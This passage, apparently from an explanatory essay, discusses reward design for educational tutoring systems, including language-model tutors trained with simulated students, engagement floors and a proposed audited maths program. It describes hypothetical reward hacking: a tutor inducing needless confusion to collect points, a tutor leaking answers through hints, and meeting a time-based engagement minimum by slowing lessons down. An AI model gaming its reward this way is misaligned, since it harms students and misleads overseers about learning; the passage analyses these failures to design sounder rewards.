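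The logic program that Tithi and colleagues studied provides a more direct test of whether a higher ICAP level brings higher scores. They compared the policy that chose error-fixing tasks only 4% of the time with one based on estimates of what each student knew. The second policy tended to give proofs with missing justifications (an active task) to students it estimated knew less, and proofs with errors (a constructive task) to those it estimated knew more. It chose error-fixing 31% of the time. Average posttest scores under the two policies were nearly identical (72.5 and 72.3), despite the large difference in the amount of constructive work.

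Students who began with weak scores averaged 69.8 on the posttest with the knowledge-based policy and 60.4 with random choice, so matching the task to the student may matter more than maximising its ICAP level. But the benefit did not differ significantly between weak and strong students, and the posttest score partly measured speed.

Neither policy was rewarded for ICAP level. The reward for the one that avoided error-fixing was

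reward = test score × (1 − time on the problem)

with time scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 80 with a time of 0.5 earns 40 points, but a score of 60 with a time of 0.2 earns 48. Tithi and colleagues suggest that this pressure to save time may explain why the algorithm avoided slower tasks, which might have taught students more than the posttest could detect.

### Resolved confusion

Tithi and colleagues also propose that future systems reward productive struggle. One way would be to give the system a point whenever a confused student goes on to give a correct explanation without help. This would be a closer measure of learning than either confusion or engagement. It would require a confusion detector, which would make many mistakes, and a reliable way to mark explanations.

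The system could earn the reward by creating needless confusion. Suppose it asks a student who understands fractions to "divide 6 by half". She wonders whether to answer 3 or 12. The system then says it meant the number ½, and she correctly explains why the answer is 12. In under a minute, it has earned a point for resolving confusion it caused. If it did this ten times in a lesson, it would earn ten points without teaching her anything. A tutor that spent the same lesson correcting her belief that longer decimals are larger would earn only one.

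Developers could subtract a point whenever confusion begins. This would remove the net reward for a confusing question, but also for a useful contradiction, and the safest policy would be never to confuse anyone.

A better fix is to give the reward only for ideas that the student got wrong on an unaided test before the lesson, to give it once for each idea, and to ask for the explanation several days later with a new example. Trick questions about familiar material would then earn no reward. But the reward would now be a test of learning with the added condition that the student was confused along the way, which would penalise a tutor whose explanation was clear enough to work the first time.

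### Training language models to teach

Developers can also reward a language model for what a student does after reading its replies. Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) scored possible replies both on how likely a model of a student was to answer correctly next and on how well the reply followed good teaching practice. They then trained a tutor to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues (2025) had a tutor hold whole conversations with a simulated student. The tutor's reward combined the student's success on the problem afterwards with a judgment of the teaching, including whether the tutor gave away the answer.

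These rewards track teaching more closely than a user's thumbs-up does, and simulated students are inexpensive and always available for testing. However, a simulated student that attempts the problem right after the conversation can still see the whole conversation, like a pupil taking a test with her notes open. A tutor could earn the reward by supplying the answer if teaching quality weren't also judged. Even when it is, the tutor may find hints that give away nearly everything without counting as a leak.

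A simulated student also gets bored, forgets the lesson over a weekend or opens another chatbot only if its designers have modelled these behaviours accurately. Sanz Ausin and colleagues trained on records of real students partly because they thought human learning was too poorly understood to simulate well. Khan Academy has used simulated users only in limited ways and relies mainly on live experiments, whose outcomes often contradict its staff's intuitions.

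Simulation could still help rule out bad tutors before children use them. To find out whether it can also identify good ones, researchers could train several tutors with different rewards, rank them by how well their simulated students did, and then randomly assign real students to the tutors. If the ranking matched the real students' scores on a later unaided test, developers would have a reason to trust the simulation for similar tutors and students.

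### Engagement as a minimum

Since students can't learn from a program they don't use, developers can treat engagement as a condition the system must meet rather than a quantity to maximise:

reward = learning − penalty × (shortfall in use below the minimum)

Once a student reaches the minimum, the shortfall is zero and further minutes add no reward. In the invented example of the two lessons on falling objects, both lessons would meet a minimum of five engaged minutes. The system would then choose the lesson that puzzled students and taught them more, because the other lesson's four extra engaged minutes would no longer count.

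A system can also exploit a minimum level of engagement. If the minimum is set in minutes, the system can meet it by slowing everything down. A minimum number of serious attempts at problems is harder to cheat. An average would let a few enthusiasts make up for pupils who never log in, so developers should instead count how many pupils fall below the minimum. They should also exempt pupils who have already passed a test on the material.

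Designers can also monitor engagement as a warning sign without including it in the reward. A sudden drop in use might mean that a page won't load, the problems have become too hard or the holidays have started. A person can find out which of these happened, but an algorithm rewarded for reversing the drop would use whatever brought students back.

### A proposed design

The following design for a school maths program with 20,000 pupils is an untested proposal. Its thresholds are starting points that the developers would have to adjust.

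| Part | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Objective | Raise scores on ten new questions that pupils answer without help four weeks after each unit, half of them transfer problems |
| Floor on use | At least 90% of pupils seriously attempt 15 problems a week, not counting those who have already passed the unit |
| Limit on unresolved confusion | No more than 5% of pupils a week spend over ten minutes stuck on one idea without receiving help |
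| Audit | Each term, randomly assign 2,000 pupils to the current policy and 2,000 to rules written by teachers, and compare their scores on an outside exam |

Between tests, the algorithm could learn from a surrogate index that includes next-problem success. The audit would show whether the index still predicted exam results. If the developers could assign pupils individually, an exam with 2,000 pupils in each group would measure the difference between the groups to within about 0.06 SD. If the index predicted that the policy would beat the teachers' rules by 0.10 SD, but the exam showed an advantage of only 0.01 SD, the developers should stop training on the index until they found out what went wrong.

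To apply the limit on confusion, the system would track repeated wrong answers and requests for help rather than pupils' faces. The limit deliberately allows short struggles. No study has established that ten minutes is the right limit, so the developers could randomly vary it between five and twenty minutes and compare later test scores. They should also check that the system doesn't stay within the limit by avoiding hard ideas. Pupils' results on the transfer problems should help to reveal this.

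The design is difficult for a small developer to use because an audit with 400 pupils could measure the difference only to within about 0.2 SD either way. That is precise enough to detect a severe failure but not an ordinary mistake. The developer might do better to use rules written by teachers and spend its limited testing time finding out which lessons work. In the trial of the German app, such rules were about as effective as a learned policy for teaching reading.
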